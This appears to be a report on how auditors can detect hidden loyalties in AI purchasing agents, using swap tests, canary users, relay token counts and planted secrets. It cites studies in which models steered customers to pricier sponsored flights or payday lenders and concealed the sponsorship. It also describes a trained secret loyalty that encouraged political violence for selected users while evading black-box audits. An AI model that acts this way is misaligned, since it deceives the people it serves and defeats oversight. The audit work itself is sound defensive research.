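In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biology rejects. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75.0 out of 100 through the API and 5.5 through the website. Thirteen of the 15 website answers were zeros, which the researchers read as a breakdown, and the other two were 40 and 42, so the low average doesn't reflect a settled view. Three months earlier, Grok's averages had been 74.8 through the API and 71.7 through the website. Gemini 3 Pro differed in the opposite direction in February, averaging 15.0 through the API and 35.7 through the website.

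For content moderation, the measured gap depends on who judges the answers. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the website and the API. With GPT-4o as the judge, the website gave the more restricted answer in 18% of pairs for both products, while the API did so in 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. The researchers collected only one answer per statement from each route. If the routes were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would happen about one time in eight. For ChatGPT, a second AI judge put the split at 78% to 5%, and the human judges put it at 3% to 1%. All the judges found the websites stricter, but they disagreed too much to show by how much. The purchasing audit avoids this problem because it records only whether the assistant bought from A.

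A stricter product isn't necessarily gentler. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models answered psychological questionnaires through both their products and the API, and they scored lower on hostility through the API.

### Can an outsider rebuild the product?

Wang and colleagues found little evidence that hidden system prompts cause these gaps. For five of the seven systems, they added publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests, which should have made the API behave like the website if the prompts were responsible. The mean absolute gap, which counts differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Averaging the 45 differences that the study lists gives smaller figures, about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but supports the same conclusion.

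In one case, the circulated prompt made the API match the website much less closely. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91% on a sentence-completion benchmark through the website, 88% through the API, and 63% through the API with the prompt. The prompts did bring the consistency of the API's answers close to that of the websites. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy in the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

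The real prompts could still explain the differences, because the circulated copies may be incomplete or out of date. The websites may also run different versions of the models, which outsiders cannot check. Still, an auditor who obtained the purchasing assistant's prompt would be unwise to add it to the bare model and assume the result behaves like the assistant.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) sets out when such a replica is worth testing. The auditor has to know the product's model and system prompt and be able to query that model automatically. If the product has safeguards outside the model, the auditor should not judge the replica on anything they affect. Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, for example, uses a calculator for arithmetic, so a replica's wrong sums are not evidence that the tutor gets sums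 wrong. The auditor should also put a small set of the same questions to the real product by hand and check that the answers match.

The researchers' own case shows that these conditions are hard to meet. They audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to find out whether it served people less well when they wrote in minority dialects of English. They entered 720 versions of shoppers' questions by hand through Amazon's app, and the dialect versions got worse answers. For example, Rufus gave the care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but linked to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?"

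Harvey and colleagues also tested a replica of Rufus. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the replica ran on GPT-4o-mini, but Amazon has said that Rufus runs on a custom model. The replica and the product therefore differed in both model and scaffold, and either could cause a difference in behavior. An auditor of the purchasing assistant would face the same problem if the software company had retrained the model for medical supplies.

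### Companies between the product and the model

A relay is a type of gateway that can sit between the assistant and the model. It resells access to several developers' models through one API, often below the official price. If the software company uses a relay to save money, the relay becomes part of the assistant's scaffold, and the hospitals may not know about it.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and that cheaper models often miss. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, and flagged a relay's version of a model if its accuracy differed from the official API's by more than chance would readily explain. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price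 had at least one flag, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, and the researchers did not choose the relays at random. Price is therefore a weak guide to whether a relay delivers what it advertises.

A flag doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model. One flagged relay wrapped its requests in what looked like a coding assistant's instructions, and those alone might lower the scores. The researchers flagged another only when they counted refusals as wrong answers.

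The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of relay and model. Nine pairs had flags both times and 19 had none, but five lost their flag and two gained one. Three of the five lost flags had rested on gaps of less than 9 points, so they may have been noise near the threshold. One of the new flags looks more like a real change, because the relay had matched the official API in the first round and fell 25 points behind it in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2026 Super Bowl had not yet taken place, but answered the same questions correctly on other attempts. This would fit a relay that sends part of its traffic to an older model.

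Wu and colleagues also sent relays some requests that described a tool but set an option forbidding its use. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls anyway, 30 in total, 24 of them from a single relay. No relay did so in the second round, and the official APIs never did. The researchers did not execute the calls, and they could not tell whether the relays had altered the responses or the models had ignored the setting. An agent could run such calls automatically, so the purchasing assistant's own software should reject any call that the request did not permit. The researchers also screened 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests and confirmed no malicious additions, but malicious routers may act only when real tools or credentials are involved.

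### Extra tokens as a sign of hidden text

Relays usually charge by the token, and with each response they report how many input tokens they are charging for. This number should cover everything the model read, including text that the customer never wrote. For two identical requests, the auditor can therefore calculate

surplus = input tokens reported by the relay − input tokens reported by the official API.

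At five of the 20 relays, the surplus was between 4,200 and 60,000 tokens. For one short question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. In all three cases, 4,224 of the tokens came from a cache, which lets a service reuse its work on text it has already processed. A system prompt would produce this pattern, because it puts the same text at the start of every request. The surplus of nearly 60,000 tokens appeared at the relay with the coding assistant's instructions, which can be very long.

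But an auditor can't tell from the size of the surplus what text was added. A block of 4,200 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, could contain tool descriptions, safety rules or an order to prefer supplier A. There may also be no hidden text, since the relay produces the count and could add 4,200 tokens to every bill. At one relay with a large surplus, Wu and colleagues compared the fall in their account balance with the cost of the reported tokens, and the two agreed to the cent. This shows that customers pay for the surplus, but not what the model read, because the balance also comes from the relay.

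Varying the length of the request can help a little in telling inserted text from inflated token counts. A fixed block of inserted text adds the same number of tokens to every request, whereas a relay that inflated its counts by a percentage would add more to long requests. A relay that added a fixed number of tokens to each bill would still look like one that inserts text.

The absence of surplus input tokens is even weaker evidence that a product has no hidden preference. An instruction such as "if offers are equal, choose A" takes about ten tokens. Three relays reported between 97 and 355 fewer input tokens than the official API for identical requests, so ordinary differences in counting could easily hide ten extra tokens. A preference in the search tool's code would add no tokens at all.

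Hospital staff never see these token counts, but an auditor might obtain them from the software company's usage records. The auditor could then count the tokens in the prompt, tool descriptions and requests that the company has disclosed. If the recorded count is much higher, the auditor could ask to see the text that accounts for the difference.

### Setting the bar for supplier A

With 500 runs per arm, the assistant's true gap of 8 points would usually produce a measured gap above the auditor's threshold of 5.6. But 8 of the 63 combinations in the Stanford study also had gaps of at least 8 points, and nobody suspected a hidden principal there. The study measured benchmark scores, not suppliers' shares, so the auditor should measure the ordinary gap in the assistant itself before looking at A.

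One way is to run both arms on products that A doesn't sell and record how far each supplier's share moves between the bare model and the assistant. Suppose that these innocent shifts have a standard deviation of 4 points after the auditor has subtracted the part due to sampling error. For a single product, the standard error of the gap was about 2.9 points. The typical size of an innocent measured gap is then

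√(2.9² + 4²) ≈ 4.9 points,

and the threshold rises to 1.96 × 4.9, or about 9.7 points. A gap of 8 points no longer stands out. More runs would help only a little, because they reduce the 2.9 and leave the 4 unchanged. Even with unlimited runs, the threshold would be about 7.8 points.

Testing A on many products helps more. Innocent shifts that vary between products partly cancel in the average, while a general loyalty to A would shift results toward A on every product. If the auditor spreads the same 500 runs per arm over ten products and the innocent shifts are independent, their contribution falls from 4 points to 4/√10, or about 1.3. The threshold for A's average gap is then about 6.2 points. Averaging works less well if the loyalty covers only gloves, because the other nine products would dilute the effect. The calibration can also go wrong if the assistant secretly favors a comparison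 supplier, because that supplier's gains would make large gaps look normal. The auditor should therefore look separately at any supplier whose share moves much more than the rest.

The auditor should repeat both arms on several dates. In the autumn of 2025, Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92. About two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75, with no official explanation, while the average through the API did not change. Kirgis and colleagues saw the behavior of one API endpoint reverse within two months. The auditor should also compare the bare model with itself across the same dates, to measure how often the test detects a change that the scaffold could not have caused. Wu and colleagues did not run a dedicated check of this kind on the official APIs, so they could not say how many of their seven changed flags were false alarms.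 If A's advantage appears once and then disappears, an update or a routing change is a likely cause, although a loyalty that operates only when contracts are up for renewal would produce the same pattern.

The gaps between chatbots and their APIs also did not obviously benefit any outside party, so such ordinary causes could not easily explain an advantage for supplier A that recurred across products and dates.

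## How do you tell whose interests a difference serves?

An agent that favors supplier A across products and dates is suspicious, but A may earn that preference by being the best-known brand or by writing clearer product descriptions. A swap test separates A's identity from these other advantages. The auditor gives the agent two versions of a task that differ only in who stands to gain, and measures how much the agent's choice changes.

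For the gloves, the auditor takes one offer, with its price, delivery terms and place in the list, and presents it once under A's name and once under D's. The other offer takes whichever name is free. Then

swap effect = P(orders the offer | it carries A's name) − P(orders the offer | it carries D's name).

If the assistant orders from A 33% of the time and from each rival about 22.3% of the time, the swap effect is 10.7 percentage points. This is larger than the 8-point gap between the assistant and the bare model because some of A's extra orders would otherwise have gone to D. By the formula used earlier, about 275 runs of each version would be enough to detect it.

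A positive result shows that the assistant favors A's name, but a model might do that only because A appeared often in its training text. The auditor can check by running the same swap on the bare model. If the bare model shows no effect, something in the scaffold probably responds to A. If it shows the same 10.7 points, the scaffold adds nothing, and the effect comes from the model or a component that both arms share. Comparing two swap effects takes more data, about 530 runs for each of the four combinations of system and name.

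Repeating the swap with B and C distinguishes an assistant that favors A from one that avoids D, since the two look the same when D is the only rival tested. If the assistant favors A, A's name will beat all three rivals. If it avoids D, D's name will lose to A, B and C.

The result of a swap also depends on what the auditor exchanges. The search code may identify suppliers by an internal number that the model never sees. If the auditor exchanged only the displayed names, the code would still favor the same offer, and the auditor would find no swap effect. Exchanging names and numbers separately helps locate the cause. If the orders follow the name, the cause is probably in the model or the text it reads, and if they follow the number, it is probably in the code. The auditor can also vary ownership, because a preference for a little-known brand that A has just bought would be hard to explain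 by fame.

Researchers can keep the offers the same and change the party the agent works for. Wadi and Ma did this with shopping agents, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). An auditor could openly tell a test copy of the assistant to work for A and use its behavior as an example of loyalty to A.

### Keeping everything else equal

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) studied sellers' claims rather than secret loyalties, but their controls suit a swap test well. They showed models two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. Each product carried the sentence equally often, and the product carrying it was shown first in exactly half of the trials.

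Randomizing the order of options keeps position from skewing the comparison, but it can also hide an assistant's preference for a position. An assistant that always orders from the first of four listed suppliers would give each about 25% of its orders in a randomized test and look indifferent. If the real search tool always listed supplier A first, the same assistant would give A every order. The auditor should therefore also report how often the assistant chose each position.

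Buecheler and colleagues also checked whether adding any sentence would help a product, regardless of what the sentence said. One control compared a claim with a neutral sentence of the same length, and another compared two neutral sentences. In the glove example, the equivalent control is to swap B and C, whom nobody suspects. Some names may sound more medical than others, and this swap shows how large such effects are.

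When favoritism is strong, the share of orders is no longer a useful measure of it. In six of the conditions that Buecheler and colleagues tested, the model chose the favored product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, so the favoritism looked about equally strong. The researchers then raised the product's price until the model chose it only half the time, which took premiums ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%. A hospital could use the same method with two identical glove offers. If the assistant kept ordering from A in most runs until A was 12% more expensive, the hospital would also have an idea of how much the favoritism could cost.

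Scoring can also favor one side. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) compared two ways of asking for a laptop recommendation and found a difference of 16.9 percentage points. Most of the difference came from requests where the scoring software could not match a free-text answer to the catalogue. An answer naming the "Dell XPS 13" could fail in one format and count in the other. In a swap test, software that recognized A's name more easily than D's would make the agent appear to favor A. This is another reason to score the orders placed.

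### Tasks with a known best answer

The auditor can also set tasks where ordering from A would be a mistake, for instance by offering the same box of gloves from all four suppliers and pricing A's 10% higher. Suppose an honest assistant chooses A by accident in 2% of these orders, and the suspect assistant chooses A in 10%. The gap is 8 points, as before, but the auditor needs only about 140 runs per arm to detect it, instead of 500, because rates near zero vary less by chance.

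However, the best answer has to be beyond dispute. Buecheler and colleagues point out that a model may take a higher price as a sign of quality, so the listings should make clear that the products are identical. This test would also miss a loyalty that only breaks ties, since an instruction such as "if offers are equal, choose A" has no effect when A costs more. An auditor therefore needs to test both equal and unequal offers.

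### Experiments with a planted sponsor

Researchers have tested how strongly models favor a beneficiary by choosing the beneficiary themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking website. For each trial, they drew three sponsoring airlines at random from a list of 23 and named them in the system prompt, with a mild instruction such as "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". The customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $699.

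Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers drew the sponsors at random, so the fame of particular airlines cannot explain this. The design works like a swap test with many names at once. But every reported rate comes from prompts that named sponsors, so there is no comparison rate for the same models without sponsors. That rate would presumably be low, given the large price difference.

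In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial and GPT-5.1 in 88%. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether these answers concealed the price or the sponsorship. The table averages their results over customer types and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship after bringing up the flight | Concealed the price after bringing up the flight |
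|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five models, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored alternative. An auditor therefore can't assume that an assistant that rarely steers users will be open about its sponsors. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking these answers would not have exposed the sponsor.

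The concealment rates depend heavily on the judge. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. On the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, GPT-4o found concealed sponsorship in 33% and another judge, gpt-oss-120b, in 5%. Even the rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71% across three judges. In an early version of the replication, a judge hit its token limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%.

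The flight experiments measured what models recommend, not what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked them which books the system had promoted. The last column gives the share of people's guesses that were right, counting anyone who had noticed no promotion as zero.

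| What the person used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

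Most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, and neither did adding labels to the persuasive chatbot. The concealed version was less effective than open persuasion but clearly more effective than the neutral chatbot. The experiment covered a single session and a cheap product that people choose by taste, so the percentages may not apply to hospital supplies.

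Salvi and colleagues also found that conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and still 29 words longer when the chatbot was hiding its aim. An auditor can measure length and caveats in the same way when an assistant advises a ward manager instead of ordering by itself. If the auditor swaps A's and D's names, the assistant should describe the same offer at about the same length and with about the same number of warnings.

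### Did the models merely obey?

One objection is that these models had no loyalty to anyone. According to a summary on SoylentNews, they "were following instructions", which a developer would usually want a model to do.

Obedience doesn't fully explain the results of the flight experiment. The instruction was only a suggestion, and under the same prompts one model recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time and another 83%. GPT-5.1 usually recommended sponsored flights more often after Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest. A co-author told Yashee in an interview that older advertising systems followed the company's orders, while chatbots have some autonomy in what they say.

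An agent can serve a hidden principal even if its model obeys instructions perfectly, because the system prompt may contain a secret line that favors that principal. The hospital loses the same amount of money whether the model obeyed such a line or acted on a preference of its own. The distinction matters mainly for deciding who is responsible and what to repair.

The objection is right about what these experiments can prove. The researchers wrote the prompts, so the results show that models can steer customers when asked to, but not how many companies ask. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI product recommendations uses queries written by researchers and sends them to APIs instead of consumer products. Some research examines real components. For example, *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures tool servers that serve advertisements to agents. Showing that a particular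 product steers its users still requires testing that product.

Planted sponsors are most useful to an auditor as positive controls, cases where the right answer is known to be yes. Before the auditor tests the purchasing assistant, a colleague could build 20 copies of a simple assistant, each instructed to favor a randomly chosen supplier, and mix them with 20 honest copies. The auditor would then test all 40 without knowing which were which. If the audit missed half of the planted preferences, finding nothing in the real assistant would be weak evidence that it has no hidden preference. The planted preferences should be about as weak as the suspected one, and some should be in the search code or stored memory, because an audit that detects preferences in system prompts may miss them elsewhere.

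### Counting the pairs that disagree

A swap test runs each task in two versions, so its results come in pairs. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) shows how to analyze pairs, using simulated travel bookings. One language model, playing a travel agency and prompted to maximize commission, wrote a message recommending a hotel and flight package. The other version was a plain template that listed the same package's price, commission rate and extras. A second model, playing the traveler, read each version and rated how well the package fitted, how much it trusted the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase seemed. A fixed formula combined these ratings with the package's value and price to determine whether the traveler accepted.

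Across 143 pairs, the traveler accepted 81 packages after the agency's message and 70 after the plain template, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. If the auditor treated these as two unrelated groups of 143, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19).

McNemar's test uses the pairing. In 130 pairs, the traveler made the same decision both times, so those pairs do not show which version was more persuasive. In 12 of the other 13, the traveler accepted only after the agency's message, and in one, only after the template. If the messages made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1, in either direction, is

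p = 2 × (1 + 13) / 2¹³ = 28 / 8,192 ≈ 0.003.

The 1 is the number of ways to get no pairs in one direction, and the 13 is the number of ways to get exactly one. The paired test is so much stronger here because it removes the differences between travelers and packages. It would help less with the gloves if every request had the same 33% chance of going to A, because the variation would then come from the model's randomness, which pairing does not remove.

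The number of disagreeing pairs limits what the test can show. With another model as the traveler, only five pairs disagreed, all in the direction of steering. Even this most extreme result possible with five pairs gives p = 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Liu later extended this version to 270 pairs, and eight disagreed, again all in the same direction (p = 0.008).

TourMart's most serious limit is that no real traveler took part. The 7.69 points come from putting one model's ratings through a formula, and Liu does not present them as the effect on real customers. Liu also selected packages close to the formula's threshold between accepting and rejecting, so an average booking would probably change less often.

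The two messages also differ in more than the commission. One is free-form sales text and the other is a terse template, and that difference in style alone could affect the ratings. In addition, 55.9% of the agency's messages contained refusals or hedges, so the test often compared a template with a message that was hardly a sales pitch. A cleaner design would have the same model write both messages and change only which package pays the commission.

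### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested whether a customer can counter a sponsored assistant by asking, in no more than thirty tokens, for a neutral table of all the flights followed by the cheapest acceptable one. This request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on average in the ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Only IBM's small Granite 4.0 Micro stayed above 1%, at 8%. Among 1,000 matched pairs from the open-weight models, the sponsored recommendation appeared only without the request in 465 pairs and only with it in six.

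The table itself may not account for much of the reduction. Asking the assistant to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship also cut the rate, to 2.4% in the open-weight models and 6.5% in the OpenAI models. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, with rates of 20.1% and 16.5%.

An auditor could use the request for a table as a quick test that needs no bare model. The auditor gives the assistant the same purchasing tasks with and without the request, using offers in which A is clearly worse. Fewer than 20 runs per version would usually be enough to detect a drop in A's orders as large as the one in the flight experiment. If A's orders nearly vanish when the assistant has to compare prices openly, something was outweighing price without the table. It might have been an innocent concern for quality or reliability, so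 the auditor should follow up with a swap test.

The probe would probably fail in two situations that Maier and colleagues did not test. If the search tool hides D's discount, the assistant will put the wrong price in the table and still choose A. And if all four offers are equivalent, the table gives the assistant no reason to choose another offer over A.

Harmful products are another exception. Wu and colleagues told models to promote two payday lenders, which charge very high interest on short loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. With a user in financial trouble, every model shown in the results recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so at most 1% of the time. In the replication, both OpenAI models recommended them in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000, although the count also included answers that mentioned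 payday loans in general. Maier and colleagues did not try the comparison table here, and it might not help, because the right choice may be to take none of the loans listed. For the purchasing assistant, the auditor should include some tasks where the best answer is to order nothing, such as checking supplies for a ward that already has enough gloves.

### When there is no obvious suspect

In all these experiments, the researchers knew who the sponsor was. A hospital may suspect a problem with its orders but have no particular supplier in mind. The auditor then needs a list of candidate principals.

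One way to build the list is to write down who could gain from the assistant's decisions and who could have influenced them. The first group includes the suppliers in the catalogue and their parent companies. The second includes the software company's owners and staff, the model's developer, and anyone who runs a marketplace, relay or tool that the assistant uses. A supplier that owns shares in the software company belongs in both groups and goes to the top of the list. Suppliers without a visible connection should stay on the list, since a secret commission would not appear in a company register. Purchasing records can help rank the suppliers, because one whose sales rose soon after the hospitals adopted the assistant should be tested early.

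The auditor should group brands by owner. If A sells gloves under three names and each gains 3 points, each gain may be too small to stand out, but together they total 9. Including a few companies with no plausible influence over the assistant also helps, much as Lamerton and Roger use wrong-principal controls. If the test flags those companies as often as the real candidates, it is detecting something other than loyalty.

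A longer list brings more false alarms. Suppose the auditor tests 20 suppliers, each of which makes one of four equivalent offers for some product. At the usual 5% threshold, an honest assistant would produce one false alarm on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

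0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but the auditor needs stronger evidence against each supplier. The constant 1.960 in the earlier formula for the number of runs becomes 3.023, so detecting a rise from 25% to 33% takes about 960 runs per arm instead of about 500. With 500 runs per arm, the auditor would detect A's advantage about 41% of the time instead of 80%. Each order shows a choice among four suppliers, so five products with 960 runs each, or 4,800 runs per arm, would cover all 20.

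The tests are related because an extra order for A is a lost order for another supplier, so Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Liu faced a similar problem after testing 36 settings of the formula, and used a permutation test that recorded only the largest of the 36 differences after each shuffle. The largest real difference, 10.49 points, exceeded nearly all of these shuffled maximums (p < 0.001). The same method works for 20 suppliers if the auditor records the largest of their 20 gains after each shuffle.

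The auditor could also save runs by testing in two rounds. The first round would use 500 runs per arm on each of the five products. The auditor would then pick the supplier with the largest gain and test only that supplier on 500 new runs per arm. The second round can use the ordinary 5% threshold because it contains a single test, and the total is 3,000 runs per arm instead of 4,800. The second round must use new runs because the largest of 20 gains will look impressive even if all of them are due to chance. However, the auditor will miss A if another supplier has the largest gain in the first round.

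None of these methods can identify a principal who is missing from the list. The beneficiary may not be a supplier. For example, a firm that wanted to know what the hospitals buy could have the assistant send it a copy of every order, and each supplier's share would stay at 25%.

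## What can invented users with varied identities reveal?

An auditor can run all the tests described so far from a single account, but may then miss favoritism toward supplier A if the purchasing assistant shows it only to certain people. Whoever arranged the favoritism would have reason to switch it off for journalists, health officials and employees of rival suppliers, and to leave it on for the people who sign large contracts. A government might also want an agent to treat its own citizens differently from foreigners.

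In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained a model whose loyalty to a particular politician depended on the user. When there was evidence that a user held extreme views which would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged that user to carry out extreme plans, including political violence. It behaved like an ordinary assistant with everyone else. An auditor who wrote as a neutral researcher could have asked thousands of questions without triggering the loyalty.

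An auditor can look for this kind of loyalty using canary users, which are invented accounts with controlled identities. The auditor makes the same request from two canaries that differ in one respect and compares the results.

### From landlords to algorithms

The method comes from the study of discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed tests for racial discrimination in housing. In paired testing, two people of different races with matching finances ask about the same apartment, so a difference in treatment is hard to attribute to anything but race. Other researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Résumés can be matched more closely than human testers, who always differ in more than race. They also reduce the risk that researchers who expect discrimination will subtly produce it.

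In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed "sock puppet audits", which test online platforms with computer programs that impersonate users. Their opening example resembles a hidden principal. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American's staff saw that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they chose ranking criteria that favored American's flights. Travel agents and competitors noticed because the first flight was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. If American had done this only on the screens of a few selected agencies, the others would have seen nothing unusual.

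A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, and no single landlord affects the result much. Sandvig and colleagues point out that an audit of an algorithm, by contrast, usually targets one company, which is likely to fight back.

### Building the accounts

Suppose the hospitals let the auditor add invented employees to the purchasing assistant. Each of these canaries needs a job title, a hospital, a history of past orders, a location, a language and perhaps affiliations, such as membership of a professional body. If the assistant reads email, the canary also needs an inbox. The auditor should work out how each detail will reach the assistant, since a job title can't activate anything if the assistant never sees it.

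Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, created accounts on the social network X and controlled their apparent age, gender and location. They signaled age through the birth date entered at registration, gender through the display name, and location by routing each account through a residential internet address in the right US state. They used profile pictures without people, such as landscapes, to avoid giving unplanned clues. The clues also have to agree with one another. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), the researchers matched each account's language and time zone to its American internet address and checked that the browser didn't leak its real location.

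An inbox can convey identity less directly. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave each invented user ten emails. Rich and poor users both received an email with the subject line "Your Annual Tax Filing", but the rich users' version reported capital gains of $847,000 and the poor users' version reported an income of $31,400. All the users were called Alex so that names could not affect the results.

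Paired canaries should also write in the same way. If the head of purchasing sends formal requests and the ward manager sends casual ones, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant responded to rank or to style. Morosini and colleagues define the quantity they want to measure as

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π].

Here E is the average, Y is the outcome, such as whether an order goes to A, and S is the identity visible to the system. The user's behavior, π, is the same in both terms, which is easy to arrange with the purchasing assistant because all the canaries can send the same sentences.

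If two canaries get the same treatment, the auditor should check whether the system had registered their differences. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts to look left-leaning or right-leaning. They then collected about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether TikTok had picked up the leaning, and excluded accounts that still failed this check after retraining. They collected the recommendations without playing the videos, because watching could have changed what TikTok recommended next. An auditor could ask the purchasing assistant to summarize the information it has about the user, preferably from a duplicate account, since the assistant may store the question in its memory.

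### Five attributes and 32 users

Suppose the assistant steers orders toward A only when the user is a head of purchasing, the hospital's glove contract is due for renewal, and nothing links the user to the press or a regulator. For these users, A's share of orders rises from 25% to 65%. An auditor who starts with a ward manager at a hospital whose glove contract is not due, and changes one attribute at a time, will find nothing, because no single change meets all three conditions.

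A factorial design tests every combination. If the auditor also varies the hospital's region and the language of the request, the five attributes, with two values each, produce 2⁵ = 32 canaries. Four of them meet all three conditions, one for each combination of region and language.

The auditor can use the same runs to study all five attributes. To study job title, the auditor compares the 16 heads of purchasing with the 16 ward managers, and to study region, regroups the same 32 users by region. An attribute's main effect is the difference between the averages of the two halves. The assistant steers four of the 16 heads of purchasing by 40 points, so the main effect of job title is 4 × 40 / 16 = 10 points. The contract and the absence of a press or regulator link also have main effects of 10 points, while region and language have none.

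The advantage grows as the auditor narrows the group, as the table shows. The last column uses the earlier formula for 80% power. It compares the group in the first row with the bare model, and each other group with users the assistant does not steer.

| Group | Users steered toward A | A's average advantage | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All canaries | 4 of 32 | 5 points | about 1,250 |
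| Heads of purchasing | 4 of 16 | 10 points | about 330 |
| Heads of purchasing with a renewal due | 4 of 8 | 20 points | about 90 |
| The same, with no link to the press or a regulator | 4 of 4 | 40 points | about 24 |

An overall advantage of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between a product and its model. In the earlier example, those differences could hide a gap of 7.8 points even with unlimited runs. Comparing canaries with each other largely avoids this problem because they all use the same assistant.

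About 660 runs, or 21 per canary, are enough to detect the 10-point main effects. The auditor should also look at each canary separately. The four affected canaries would order from A in about 14 of their 21 runs and the other 28 in about five, although one or two of those 28 would probably reach nine by chance. New runs with the suspicious canaries can confirm the pattern.

Each additional attribute doubles the number of canaries needed, so ten attributes would require 1,024. The auditor can test a carefully chosen half of the combinations, but then can't separate some joint effects from others. No factorial design covers an attribute the auditor didn't think of. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the relevant attribute was a political opinion, which a list of job titles and regions would leave out.

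### Planted secrets

Comparing orders will not expose a hidden principal who only wants information. To detect one, the auditor can plant a secret (a fake credential, address or document) whose later use shows that someone took it. Each invented user could have an email address that appears nowhere outside its own account. If a salesperson from supplier A writes to that address, the information has leaked. A fake login for an empty supplier portal works the same way, because the portal can record every attempt to use it. Outside testers have already planted credentials to catch dishonest routers.

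If each canary has different secrets, the secrets that get used also show whom the leak affects. For example, if someone contacts only the canaries who are heads of purchasing, that would suggest an interest in people who can sign contracts.

If someone uses a secret, that doesn't prove the assistant leaked it, since someone could have broken into the email server. The auditor can narrow down the source by putting different secrets in the inbox, the order form, the assistant's memory and an account that the assistant never touches. If someone uses the secret from that account, the leak probably didn't come from the assistant. If no one uses any of the secrets, that is only weak evidence that the assistant is honest, because a supplier could study the orders to set its prices without contacting anyone.

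### Richer users, pricier flights

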